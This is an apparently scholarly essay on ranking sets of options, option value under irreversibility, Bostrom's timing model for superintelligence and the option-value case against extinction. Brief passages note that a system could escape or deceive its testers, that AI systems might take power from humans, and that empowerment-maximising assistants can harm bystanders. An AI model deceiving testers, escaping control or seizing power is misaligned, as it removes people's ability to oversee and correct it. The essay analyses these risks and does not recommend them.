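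Length also depends on which quantity we measure. Suppose Ben's arm is 1 metre long, he keeps it straight, and we measure the height of his hand from where it hangs. To raise his hand from 0 to 0.5 metres he turns his arm through 60 degrees, but from 0.5 to 1 metre he turns it only 30. The two ranges are equal in height, but the lower one is twice as large in angle. Neither quantity is obviously the correct measure of his freedom. In *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments* (2009), Vannucci and Savaglio set out the conditions under which a ranking by volume is also a ranking by freedom. They call these conditions "quite unusual" and suggest that this may be why economists have ignored volume when they study welfare.

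Klemisch-Ahlert's own proposal accounts for similarity by treating options as points in space and counting a new one only if it is not a mixture of the old ones. One of her reasons is that people who choose many times can produce the mixtures themselves. A farmer who can sow only barley or only wheat each year can still average half of each by alternating. This reasoning is much weaker for a decision a society makes only once. If a valley can be either wholly flooded or left alone, nobody can average the two, so a small dam would be a real addition.

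### Carter's units of space and time

Carter tries to save Steiner's fraction by defining what counts as one action. If a driver puts her arm out of the window to signal a turn, she has moved her arm, put it outside the car and signalled. On one theory of action, these are three acts, and since we could keep adding descriptions forever, there may be infinitely many acts. Carter adopts the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that they are one bodily movement under three descriptions.

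There are still infinitely many movements, since space and time seem to be infinitely divisible. Carter therefore proposes choosing a smallest unit of each and treating movements as different only if they occupy different cells of the resulting grid. With units of a centimetre, Ann can raise her hand through about 100 cells and Ben through about 200. Carter then gives more weight to actions with more extensive foreseeable effects. If Ann can start an avalanche by clapping and Ben can only make a noise, her clap adds more to her freedom, in proportion to the extra space and time the avalanche takes up. If two actions would lead to the same events, such as firing a gun with either hand, he counts the shared events once. He thinks this also deals with near-duplicates, since similar actions tend to have overlapping effects.

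Cote questions whether Carter needs a grid. If physical extent determines how much each action counts, we could measure the region that a person and the effects of her actions could occupy, just as we measure a room's volume without assuming that space is made of discrete units. Carter's repair would then be another way of measuring volume, and it would assume that larger effects mean more freedom. That is hard to accept for many freedoms people care about. Praying takes up far less space than starting an avalanche, but a generation that lost the freedom to pray would not think it had lost less than if it had lost the freedom to start avalanches.

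Carter's restriction to foreseeable effects also leaves out inventions that later generations have yet to make. For practical use, he suggests estimating people's freedom partly from the market value of their property and skills. Applied to generations, this method would make it quite easy to replace a lost species with money, the kind of exchange Weiss's separate principle of options is meant to question.

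### Weighting options by their value

We could instead let good options count for more than bad ones. In Fayard and colleagues' framework, an option consists of a person's levels of several kinds of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility. They first discard any option that is no better than another in any respect and worse in at least one. They then value the remaining options with an adjustable measure, which ranges from counting only the best option to also considering how many equally desirable options are available.

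A simpler formula than theirs shows how such a dial can work. Give each option a value *v* and let a set be worth

(Σ *v*ᵏ)^(1/*k*).

Suppose two strains have values of 6 and 3. If *k* is 1, the set is worth 9, the sum of the two values. If *k* is 2, it is worth about 6.7, and if *k* is 10, it is worth hardly more than 6, the value of the better strain alone. If every option has a value of 1 and *k* is 1, the formula gives the number of options.

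Whether this concedes the outcome-based view depends on the value of *k*. If only the best option counts, a spare option that nobody would choose adds nothing, and the objector is right. With *k* at 1, the second strain adds 3 to the total even if nobody ever sows it, so its value does not come from its outcomes. But then it is hard to explain why the value of an unused option should depend on how good the result would have been if someone had used it. Carter has a related worry, because he thinks liberals need freedom to be an independent standard, not defined by other goods they can already measure, such as well-being. A measure built from the value of each option would not be independent in that way.

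Someone also has to supply the values, but Weiss's reason for conserving options was that nobody knows what later generations will value. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster 2010) uses a collection of preferences that a person might turn out to have. One set of options offers more effective freedom than another if, for every preference in the collection, it contains an option better than everything in the other set. If the collection contains just one preference, only the best option matters. With a suitable wider collection, Foster's approach can reproduce the ranking by number of options. Considering many possible preferences fits the case of unknown successors much better than using a single list of values. The approach also stays close to the outcome-based view, because only the best available option matters for each possible preference.

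### How people rank small sets

When asked about freedom, most people seem to count options. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about two imaginary patients, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who differed only in which hospitals their insurance plans covered. Each hospital had separate scores for staff and comfort, and participants were told that the choice of hospital would not affect the patients' health. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said who had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and, all things considered, whose plan was better.

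The researchers matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 rules. For freedom, 68% of participants fitted rules based mainly on the number of options, including 38% who fitted pure counting. Only 11% fitted rules based on the best option. For the overall quality of the plan, more participants fitted rules based on the best option (37%) than rules based on number (16%), and the rest were spread over many other rules.

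Respondents were almost as likely to say that a plan offered more freedom when it gained a hospital very similar to the two it already covered (73%) as when it gained a clearly different one (75%). They disagreed more about No choice. When they compared a plan covering one good hospital with a plan covering one mediocre hospital, 55% called the patients equally free, but 42% said the patient with the good hospital was freer.

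One comparison added a very bad hospital, with scores of 20 and 30 out of 100, to a plan with two good ones. Of the participants, 55% said the patient had gained freedom, but only 25% thought his plan was better, and 28% thought it was worse. So a person can think someone has more freedom without thinking he is better off for it.

Many participants, however, valued freedom beyond the best option. In 48% of cases where a participant thought one plan gave more freedom but its best hospital was no better than the other plan's, the participant still preferred the plan with more freedom. Of the people who faced such a case, 85% did so at least once. About a third of those who faced the choice even preferred, at least once, a plan whose best hospital was worse. Ferreira and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the patients' tastes cannot explain this, since participants also preferred more freedom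 when the extra hospital was worse in both respects.

It is easier to show that people make these judgements than to establish how much weight the judgements deserve. Participants judged on behalf of strangers and had nothing at stake themselves. For each pair, the question about the better plan always came last, so participants may still have been thinking about the earlier question on freedom. Nobody compared more than three hospitals with another set, so the survey doesn't show how people would rank infinite ranges or options that nobody has invented. It does suggest that a duty to leave successors a larger *number* of options would fit how people use the word "freedom" better than how they judge whether someone is well provided for.

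### Empowerment

Researchers in artificial intelligence have a measure that stays finite without Carter's grid. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated an agent's actions as if they were messages that the agent sends through its surroundings to a later state of the world. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its actions could carry:

max I(*A*; *S*′),

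where *A* is the action and *S*′ is the later state. The term I(*A*; *S*′) is their mutual information, or how much an observer who saw the later state would learn about which action the agent had taken. The maximum runs over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions, so the measure concerns what the agent could do and not what it usually does.

Suppose a panel has four buttons, each of which reliably lights a different lamp. Whoever presses them has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, only three results are possible and empowerment drops to about 1.6 bits, because a second button with the same effect adds nothing.

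A hand has infinitely many possible heights, but it also trembles, and the tremor blurs heights that are very close together. If the disturbance follows a bell curve, engineers speak of a Gaussian channel, and its capacity is

½ log₂ (1 + signal/noise).

The signal is the average power of the movements the agent can make, which grows with the square of their size, and the noise is the average power of the disturbance. If the ratio for Ann's hand is 15, she has ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, or about four distinguishable results. Ben can move twice as far with the same tremor, so his signal is four times as strong and his ratio is 60. He therefore has almost 3 bits, or about eight results. These figures are approximate because the formula is exact only for a limit on average power, not for a fixed range. If a law halved Ben's range, he would lose about 1 bit, although a count of his options would not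 change.

The noise serves the same purpose as Carter's smallest unit, and its size has a physical basis. But we still have to decide which features of the later state matter and how much later to look. A red car and a blue car that take a traveller to the same station give one result if we record only the traveller's location, and two if we also record the car's colour. Empowerment also doesn't distinguish important results from trivial ones, so choosing among four lamp colours gives as many bits as choosing among four careers.

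An assistant that aims to increase a person's empowerment does not need to know what she wants. Its designers reason, as in Carter's argument from ignorance, that more control should help her whatever her goal turns out to be. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write code. They trained an assistant to write the predictable stretches of code and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. The training used existing text and needed no human ratings.

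In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer. In tests on difficult problems with a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a model trained only to imitate existing code. The study's sample was small, and predictable code can still be important, since common mistakes are also easy to predict. The results show that the assistant was useful, which is an instrumental reason for empowering people.

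A more serious criticism is that empowering the user can harm other people. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), built simple simulated worlds in which an assistant helped one person while another shared the space. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment could greatly reduce the other person's rewards and influence over her surroundings. Maximising the two people's empowerment jointly reduced the harm, but the user did less well.

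Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that covers everyone's long-term power and gives extra weight to people who have little. They have to choose how much extra weight to give, because measuring how many options each person has doesn't determine it. As with the bystander, an assistant protects the options of people not yet born only if its designers include them in the sum.

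## The value of waiting before damming a wild river

Someone who cares only about outcomes still has a reason to keep options open if people will know more later and one of their choices can't be undone. Economists worked out what follows from these two conditions in 1974, in studies of building on wild land.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered a natural area whose future worth is uncertain and which can't be restored once developed. They showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Claude Henry studied a ring motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often.

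### What learning adds

The usual illustration is a hydroelectric dam that would flood a beautiful valley. Suppose a dam built now yields 10 at once and 60 later. If people leave the river wild, they will later learn whether it is worth 100 or 0, which are equally likely. They can still build then, but they will have missed the early 10. Once they flood the valley, they can never get the river back.

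| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + 60 = 70 |
| Wait, then build whatever happens | 60 |
| Wait, then keep the river whatever happens | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80 |

A planner who works only with averages compares 70, 60 and 50 and builds the dam, while one who expects to learn something waits. The option value is 80 − 60 = 20. All of it comes from the half of cases in which she discovers that the river is worth 100 and keeps it, when she would otherwise have built a dam worth 60. She gains 40 with a probability of one half, for an expected gain of 20.

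The 20 is already part of the 80, so the option adds no further value of its own. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's cost-benefit manual, likewise treats option value as a reminder to decide rationally, not as a component of an environment's total economic value. If the river turns out to be worthless, the planner builds late and gets 60 instead of 70, and the unused option doesn't make up for that loss, just as an unused strain of barley wouldn't.

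Economists also use a second measure, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment, of how much a decision-maker gains from being able to postpone. For this dam the gain is only 10, because a planner who couldn't postpone would build now and get 70. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two measures are always equal, but his proof works only if the planner would leave the land alone even without expecting to learn, and here she would build. Traeger (2014) later explained in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the older measure captures the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve, while Dixit and Pindyck's captures the net value of preserving. The two differ here by 10, which is what the planner gives up by waiting.

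### Kreps on preference for flexibility

In the dam example, the planner knows what might happen and how likely it is. The economist David Kreps instead asked what we can infer about people from the menus they prefer. Leaving aside the early 10, our planner values the menu {dam} at 60, {river} at 50 and {dam, river} at 80. If she already knew which option she would pick, the menu with both options would be worth no more to her than the better of the two single-option menus.

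Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, assumed that a person ranks all menus consistently and never ranks a menu below a part of it. He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it does not help either. He proved that anyone like this behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Her ranking fits the formula used for the barley strains, with her possible future tastes in place of the weather and the probabilities included in how much she would like each option.

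Kreps later reinterpreted his theorem as an account of contingencies that people cannot foresee. This reading fits a generation that wants to leave its successors room to respond to discoveries nobody can list. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the theorem by having people rank a richer collection of menus, which determines the list of tastes uniquely. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer fewer options.

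We can always describe the value of options as instrumental, but that doesn't show that it always is. Pattanaik and Xu's rule, which ranks menus by the number of options they contain, has both of the features that Kreps required. If we imagine one possible taste for each option, held by someone who wants only that option, then the number of options in a menu equals the number of these tastes it can satisfy. Somebody who valued every option for its own sake would therefore rank menus exactly as if she were uncertain about what she would want.

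*Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher 2015) uses a similar equivalence, between ranking menus by diversity and ranking them by flexibility. The two rankings have the same mathematical form but need different support. The first depends on a judgement about which kinds of option people ought to have, and the second on facts about what they may come to prefer. Sher's example is Ann, who would never criticise her government because she believes in loyalty to it no matter what. The freedom to criticise has no instrumental value for her, but most people would object if the government took it away. Sher thinks this might lead someone to see intrinsic value in that freedom. A defender of the outcome-based view can answer that nobody could be so sure of Ann's loyalty, and that governments tend to misjudge, in their own favour, who would never complain. If we stipulate that the government is right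 about her, the remaining objection seems to be mostly to the government's conduct, and hardly at all to what Ann has lost.

### Where waiting stops paying

In the dam example, the case for waiting depends on the chance, *p*, that the river proves valuable. Waiting is worth 100*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 + 40*p*, which beats the 70 from building now if *p* is above 25%. A planner who works only with averages compares 70 with 100*p* and keeps the river only if *p* is above 70%. If *p* is between 25% and 70%, she floods the valley when she should have waited, which is the bias Henry identified.

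If nobody will learn anything, the option value is zero, and the planner should build now and collect 70. Poor information may not be worth waiting for either. Suppose surveyors will judge the river correctly 80% of the time. After a good report the river is worth 80 on average, so the planner keeps it, and after a bad report she builds a dam worth 60. Waiting therefore yields 70 on average, the same as building now, so a less reliable survey would not be worth waiting for.

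Building now is also better if its early benefit exceeds 20. The same is true if people could later remove the dam and restore the river for less than 20, because they could enjoy the early benefit, learn what the river was worth, and reverse the decision if building was a mistake. The OECD chapter notes that irreversibility has many degrees. People who have cleared an old forest may be able to grow another that looks much like it, though its ecology will be different.

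The discussion so far has assumed that information arrives whatever the planner does, but sometimes people can get it only by going ahead with the project. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier assumes that only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and shows that the case for waiting can then disappear. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

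Waiting can also do permanent harm. Suppose the river floods the towns below it, and building the dam now would prevent deaths, a benefit the planner values at 15. That raises the early benefit to 25, so building now is worth 85 and waiting is worth 80. Advice to avoid the irreversible choice doesn't help this planner, because the deaths from waiting are as permanent as the loss of the valley from building.

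Climate policy poses a similar problem to damming a river. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, points out that a dam irreversibly destroys the valley and uses up money that nobody can recover, and that both are reasons to wait. With greenhouse gases, the two considerations conflict. Carbon dioxide accumulates, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but early cuts commit money to equipment that may turn out to be unnecessary. In economic models of the 1990s, William Nordhaus found that allowing for uncertainty raised the best level of emission cuts by about half, whereas Alistair and David Ulph found that the prospect of better information should usually lower it. In Ha-Duong's own calculations, the irreversible harm to the climate mostly outweighed the risk of wasted investment.

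Option value may also be small compared with mistakes in valuation. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues. They found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than other questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

### When better information is a reason to leave less

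The 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices, like the dam, and cases where benefits rise linearly. If people can choose how much to use now, expecting to learn more later is not always a reason to use less. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews the known exceptions. The most instructive comes from the economist Larry Epstein.

In Epstein's example, a person spreads her wealth over three periods. Whatever she saves in the first, she can spend or invest in the second, so saving keeps her options open. Before choosing, she will learn something about how well the investment will pay. If she doesn't mind spending much more in one period than in another, the prospect of learning makes her save more, so that she can take advantage of good news. But if she strongly prefers steady spending, it makes her save less, because better information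 will let her get more out of her savings later, and she spends more at the start to even things out.

Narain and colleagues consider this a special case, because standard models of investment add up the benefits over time. It is less special when the periods are generations, because many people think justice requires a fairly even distribution between them. Someone who holds that view could argue that better-informed successors will manage with a smaller inheritance.

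Another apparent exception concerned a firm that must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price makes some firms buy more machines and others fewer, so Epstein concluded that it does not reliably favour flexibility. Narain and colleagues reply that he had not identified the flexible choice. Owning few machines lets the firm vary its output more if workers can easily replace machines; otherwise, owning many does. If flexibility is measured by the range of possible output, the prospect of learning the price always moves the firm towards it. The defence is reasonable, but it depends on choosing what to measure, as every attempt to compare sets of options did.

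### When to build superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this kind of reasoning to advanced AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Developing it could be fatal, but about 170,000 people die every day without it. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

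His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

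He then lets people choose a date. Each year of delay allows more safety research, which reduces the risk by a fixed proportion, but about 2.5% of people die while they wait. His solution amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Beyond that point, further safety work adds fewer expected years of life than people lose by dying in the meantime. With these figures, the best delays are:

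| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Long delays make sense only when safety improves at a moderate rate or the starting risk is very high. If safety improves quickly, people soon have little left to gain by waiting, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves almost nothing unless the danger is extreme. Bostrom finds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, and that a large improvement in the quality of life is a reason to launch sooner.

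Waiting is better in this version of the model because the system becomes safer, as if the river grew more valuable each year. Nobody learns anything, so there is no option value in the strict sense. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that delay can be better only if we expect to decide with better information or expect the action itself to become more beneficial.

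In a later model, Bostrom lets researchers learn about the risk as they work. When the first system capable of superintelligence exists, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Each time researchers have cut the risk by a fifth, they run a new test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four times out of five. Like the surveyors' reports on the river, these tests expose terrible systems but don't distinguish well between moderate risks. The best plan is now to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. Unless the risk was high to begin with, this usually means launching within a year or two.

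He expects researchers to learn most once they have the real system, because they can examine it directly and use it to speed up their work. He therefore favours building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This would avoid Charlier's problem, since researchers could get the information by building the system without yet releasing it. But this works only if people can build and test the system safely. If it could escape or deceive its testers, they would have made the irreversible choice before the pause began.

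Delay does other harm besides deaths from disease and old age. This harm falls most heavily on people who are old, ill or poor, who have the least to lose from a gamble and the least time to wait for better odds. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might continue in secret or move to less careful countries, faster computers might accumulate and cause a sudden leap when the pause ended, or a temporary halt might become a permanent ban. He doesn't think his models support any particular policy by themselves.

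The mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls accelerating AI an abhorrent position in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom counts Häggström's survival among the interests at stake, so they must disagree partly about how dangerous AI is and how much safer delay would make it.

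Another part concerns people who do not yet exist and never will if everyone dies. A calculation limited to the living leaves that loss out. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising the risk of extinction but set it aside because of length. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already weighed the one-off danger of launching AGI against the continuing dangers humanity faces without it. Even on that basis, accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational, though people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

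Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from other causes, and a successful superintelligence would end that danger. For a rough calculation, we can put this figure into Bostrom's formula in place of the 2.5% of people who die each year. If safety work cuts the risk from superintelligence by 10% a year, the acceptable level of that risk falls from about 19% to just under 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay grows from about 9 years to about 38.

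None of these models counts the harm of lock-in, MacAskill's concern that everyone could survive a launch that permanently settles who governs. Including it would favour a longer delay if people could use the time to make lock-in less likely. The models that include learning also assume that later decision-makers will use what they know well. Bostrom warns that safety tests are worth much less if decision-makers are unwilling or unable to act on the results.

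## Surviving now so that descendants can decide

The planner who waited before damming the river could trust the later decision because she would make it herself. People who study humanity's long-term future have used similar reasoning about human extinction, though in that case strangers will make the later decision. Some of them doubt that a future with people in it will be good overall, since it might contain vast numbers of miserable lives. According to the option value argument, they should still try to prevent extinction, because descendants can end humanity if the future goes badly, but nobody can restart it once it has died out.

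### The steps of the argument

Bostrom gave an early version in 2013. He reasoned that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should protect humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity continues, it can always let itself go extinct later or, more realistically, greatly reduce its numbers. Siebe Rozendal, in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from his 2019 philosophy thesis, quotes both of them and breaks the reasoning into premises. With a few unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

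1. We do not know whether a future with humanity in it will be good or bad overall.
2. Extinction is irreversible, but survival is not.
3. Later people will know more than we do, both about the facts and about ethics.
4. If they learn that the future is going to be bad, they will stop it.
5. So we should prevent extinction now, even if we doubt that the future will be good.

Descendants could stop without everyone dying. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider descendants who decide not to settle other planets. Nearly all the people and other sentient beings who might ever live would live away from Earth, so a civilisation that stayed on Earth would avoid most of the possible harm but also forgo most of the possible good.

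The second step has a small gap. Earth will probably support complex life for several hundred million more years, so another intelligent species might evolve after us. Rozendal answers that extinction would still be irreversible in the sense that matters, because nobody could choose to undo it after learning something new. Like most critics, he objects mainly to the fourth step.

### Who would be in a position to stop

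Lukas Gloor wrote *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* for people whose first moral concern is to prevent suffering and other bad things. Some of these readers were unsure whether to hold such a view, and had heard that even a small credence in a more hopeful one, perhaps 1% to 20%, was enough to make preventing extinction a top priority. The reasoning was that humanity would have survived to enjoy its future if the hopeful view was right, and that wise descendants would otherwise recognize that the pessimistic view was right and stay on Earth.

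Gloor replies that under this plan, people would act on the pessimistic view only in the futures where they least need to. If careful, altruistic thinkers control the future, they will already have averted most of the ways it could go badly. He expects most future suffering to come from futures where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control.

According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, descendants can use the option well only if they have good enough values, understand what settling space would be like, and are willing to act on moral reasons against strong economic incentives. They must also coordinate well enough that no group sets out on its own. The option is worth something only if they pass a fairly high threshold on all of these conditions, so modest progress on each doesn't help. Rozendal reduces the conditions to two, the ability to change course and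 the motivation to do so, and points out that a society with both would probably not be heading for a terrible future.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 forum post, collects these replies and adds one from the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni. If people settle distant star systems before they have thought through what they want, the settlements may be too far apart to ever coordinate on a moral question. AI systems might also permanently take power from humans, who would then have no say in whether to stop.

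### How much depends on the match between deciders and futures

Some invented figures show how strong this objection is. Suppose 40% of possible futures are bad, each worth −100, and stopping one makes it worth 0. Suppose 60% of deciders are wise enough to stop a bad future. If wise deciders are equally common in good and bad futures, the option to stop raises expected value by 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 24.

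Now suppose that everyone in charge of a bad future is indifferent to the harm, while everyone in charge of a good one is wise. The share of wise deciders is still 60%, but the option prevents no harm, because the people who would stop a bad future never face one. So the option's value depends on how wise our descendants would be in bad futures, not just on how wise they will be on average.

The truth probably lies somewhere between these cases. If one bad future in ten has wise deciders, the option saves 4. But deciders can also make the opposite mistake and end a future that would have been good. If good futures are worth 100 each, the results are:

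| Deciders | Bad futures stopped | Good futures stopped by mistake | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally wise in good and bad futures | 60% | none | 24 |
| Mostly indifferent in bad futures | 10% | none | 4 |
| Always indifferent in bad futures | none | none | 0 |
| Mostly indifferent in bad futures, sometimes mistaken in good ones | 10% | 10% | −2 |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give their own made-up example, which also includes uncertainty about ethics. They give equal chances to a view focused on preventing harm and to a balanced view that also values creating good lives. They also give equal chances to a future run by good people and one run by indifferent agents. On the harm-focused view, settling space is worth −100 under indifferent agents and −10 under good people. On the balanced view, it is worth −5 and 100 respectively. These four values average −3.75. Good people would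 stop if the harm-focused view turned out to be right, which changes the −10 to 0 but leaves the −100 unchanged. The average rises to −1.25, so the option to stop is worth 2.5.

In a fuller model, they put the value of the future, in arbitrary units, between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, and found an option value of 0.07. As with the dam, they treat this option value as part of the future's expected value, not as a separate kind of value.

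None of these critics recommends letting humanity die out. The 2023 post concludes that people should devote some effort to improving the futures in which humanity survives. Gloor thinks that people focused on preventing suffering should not increase the risk of extinction, partly because they owe cooperation to the many people who want humanity to continue. Brauner and Grosse-Holz favour preventing extinction for other reasons, including that whoever settled space in humanity's place might well do it worse, and that work against extinction often promotes peace and cooperation.

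### When wise people would face a bad future

The option keeps some value because good people can still end up on a bad course. Gloor gives three reasons to expect this, or otherwise to value the survival of descendants. First, some risk of terrible outcomes will remain even after long and careful reflection. Second, descendants will know more about the world and might discover, for instance, that the universe already contains suffering that only a surviving civilisation could relieve. Third, if many people come to hold a hopeful view after long reflection, the future may be better by that view's standards than it looks today. He thinks these reasons make preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so.

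The size of the option value therefore depends on what a person is unsure about. Someone who trusts future people but doesn't know whether creating happy lives matters morally has a good reason to leave the question to them, but deferring gains nothing for someone who fears that the people in charge won't care about others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw this distinction, and it explains much of the disagreement, because Bostrom's version began from uncertainty about ultimate aims, while the critics mostly worry about who will hold power.

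Critics and defenders can agree on how likely deciders are to be wise and still disagree about how closely wisdom is linked to good outcomes. The claim that wise people would already have averted most disasters seems right for disasters that develop slowly and within their control. It seems less convincing when a society inherits a bad situation from careless predecessors, or discovers that it has been harming creatures it had thought unable to suffer. In present-day societies, some people want to end factory farming and there is some ability to do so, yet the practice continues. A similar society might later stop a much larger harm, though the record so far gives little reassurance.

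### Options that descendants might misuse

One reader of the 2023 post commented that option value also brings "option disvalue", because keeping options open also leaves open the chance that people lose control and create the worst possible future. Rozendal similarly argues that a small group that could end humanity to prevent a disaster could also end it when the future looked wonderful.

Another commenter doubted that even a thoughtful humanity would choose well. People might accept a risk of enormous suffering in return for enormous benefits, support harsh retribution, or punish groups they dislike. The commenter thought the argument works best for keeping one's own options open, though even then one might become selfish or corrupt. This objection is partly about disagreement, so it should worry people with ordinary values less than people with unusual values, who will expect almost any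 successors to choose badly.

The method used for the barley strains valued a set of options by assuming that somebody would pick the best one in each circumstance. If the person who chooses may have other aims, the value of the set to us is instead

Σ *p(s)* × *v(c(s), s)*,

where *c(s)* is the option that the holder will actually choose in circumstance *s*, and *v* is how good we judge the result to be. Adding an option can lower this sum, because the holder may choose the new option when something better was available. An option is worth what its holder will do with it.

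Some options depend less than others on the virtue of the people who inherit them. A seed bank doesn't require especially virtuous farmers, because they will sow a drought-resistant strain in a drought in order to eat. The option to stop a bad future is among the least reliable, because the people who could stop it may be living well, and those with most to gain may be animals, digital minds or a powerless underclass.

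Another commenter therefore had fair grounds to complain that the post's title refers to "the option value argument" as if there were only one. The commenter worried that readers would remember the post as showing that keeping options open never works. The EA Forum's entry on *Option value* applies the idea much more widely, including to career choice and climate change. The post's objection concerns options whose value depends on a later decider's goodwill. It even supports some ways of preserving options, such as preventing a dictatorship, because these affect who will decide. MacAskill's viatopia similarly combines open options with habits of reflection and good debate.

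### A defence of deferring to successors

More recently, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) defends the argument against a broader sceptical claim. DiGiovanni argues that people are unaware of so many relevant possibilities that they cannot justify preferring any action for its overall effect on everyone's welfare. The essay compares committing to an action now with gathering information first and then choosing from a set that still includes that action. Successors who gather information will choose whatever they then rank highest. Since the original action is still available, none of them can consider their choice worse than it. We can know this even if we cannot imagine what they will discover.

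But a dictator also prefers his own choice by his own standards, so this agreement is evidence for us only if the successors are trying to achieve what we care about. The essay accepts this condition, requiring justified trust in the successors and reaching no conclusion if they are biased. It also requires that gathering information removes no options and has no effects large enough to outweigh the benefit of a better choice.

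These conditions are reasonable for a committee that postpones a grant by six months, but they are very hard to meet in the case of extinction, where the waiting period is the rest of human history. During that time people could settle space, build new kinds of minds or hand power to a tyrant. The defence therefore shows that deferring can be rational in principle, but it does not answer the objection from indifferent rulers.

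### If the holders are AI systems or a small group

Recent discussion has moved from whether humanity will survive to who will be in charge if it does. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), a forum debate, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that the risk from AI is almost entirely about the quality of futures in which "we" survive, including futures in which all humans die. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes the same shift among people who give great weight to the distant future. Many of them now worry more that a few people will use AI to gain extreme power.

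MacAskill replied to Hutchinson that AI safety is about who guides the future, since a civilisation run by AI would spread to the stars too. He gave a below 1% chance that something happens by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and an above 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of that civilisation. If AI systems did take power, he thought it more likely than not, and perhaps 80% likely, that humans would survive past 2100, because keeping some people alive would take almost none of the AI systems' resources. Another commenter thought there were strong arguments that extinction was the most likely result.

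If MacAskill is right, humanity could survive and still lose the option that survival was supposed to protect, because AI systems would decide whether to stop. It would not be enough for those systems to think carefully first. A commenter on the 2023 post imagined machines whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and which pause for a long reflection on whether to make them green or blue.

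AI systems would not necessarily be worse holders than people. Gloor expects that a superintelligence with compassionate goals would prevent much of the suffering that an indifferent one would cause. He also warns of near misses, in which a system has almost the right values. For example, designers might tell a system to create as many happy minds as possible without understanding what makes a mind happy, and it might then fill the universe with minds that suffer. Such a system could do more harm than one whose goals had nothing to do with people.

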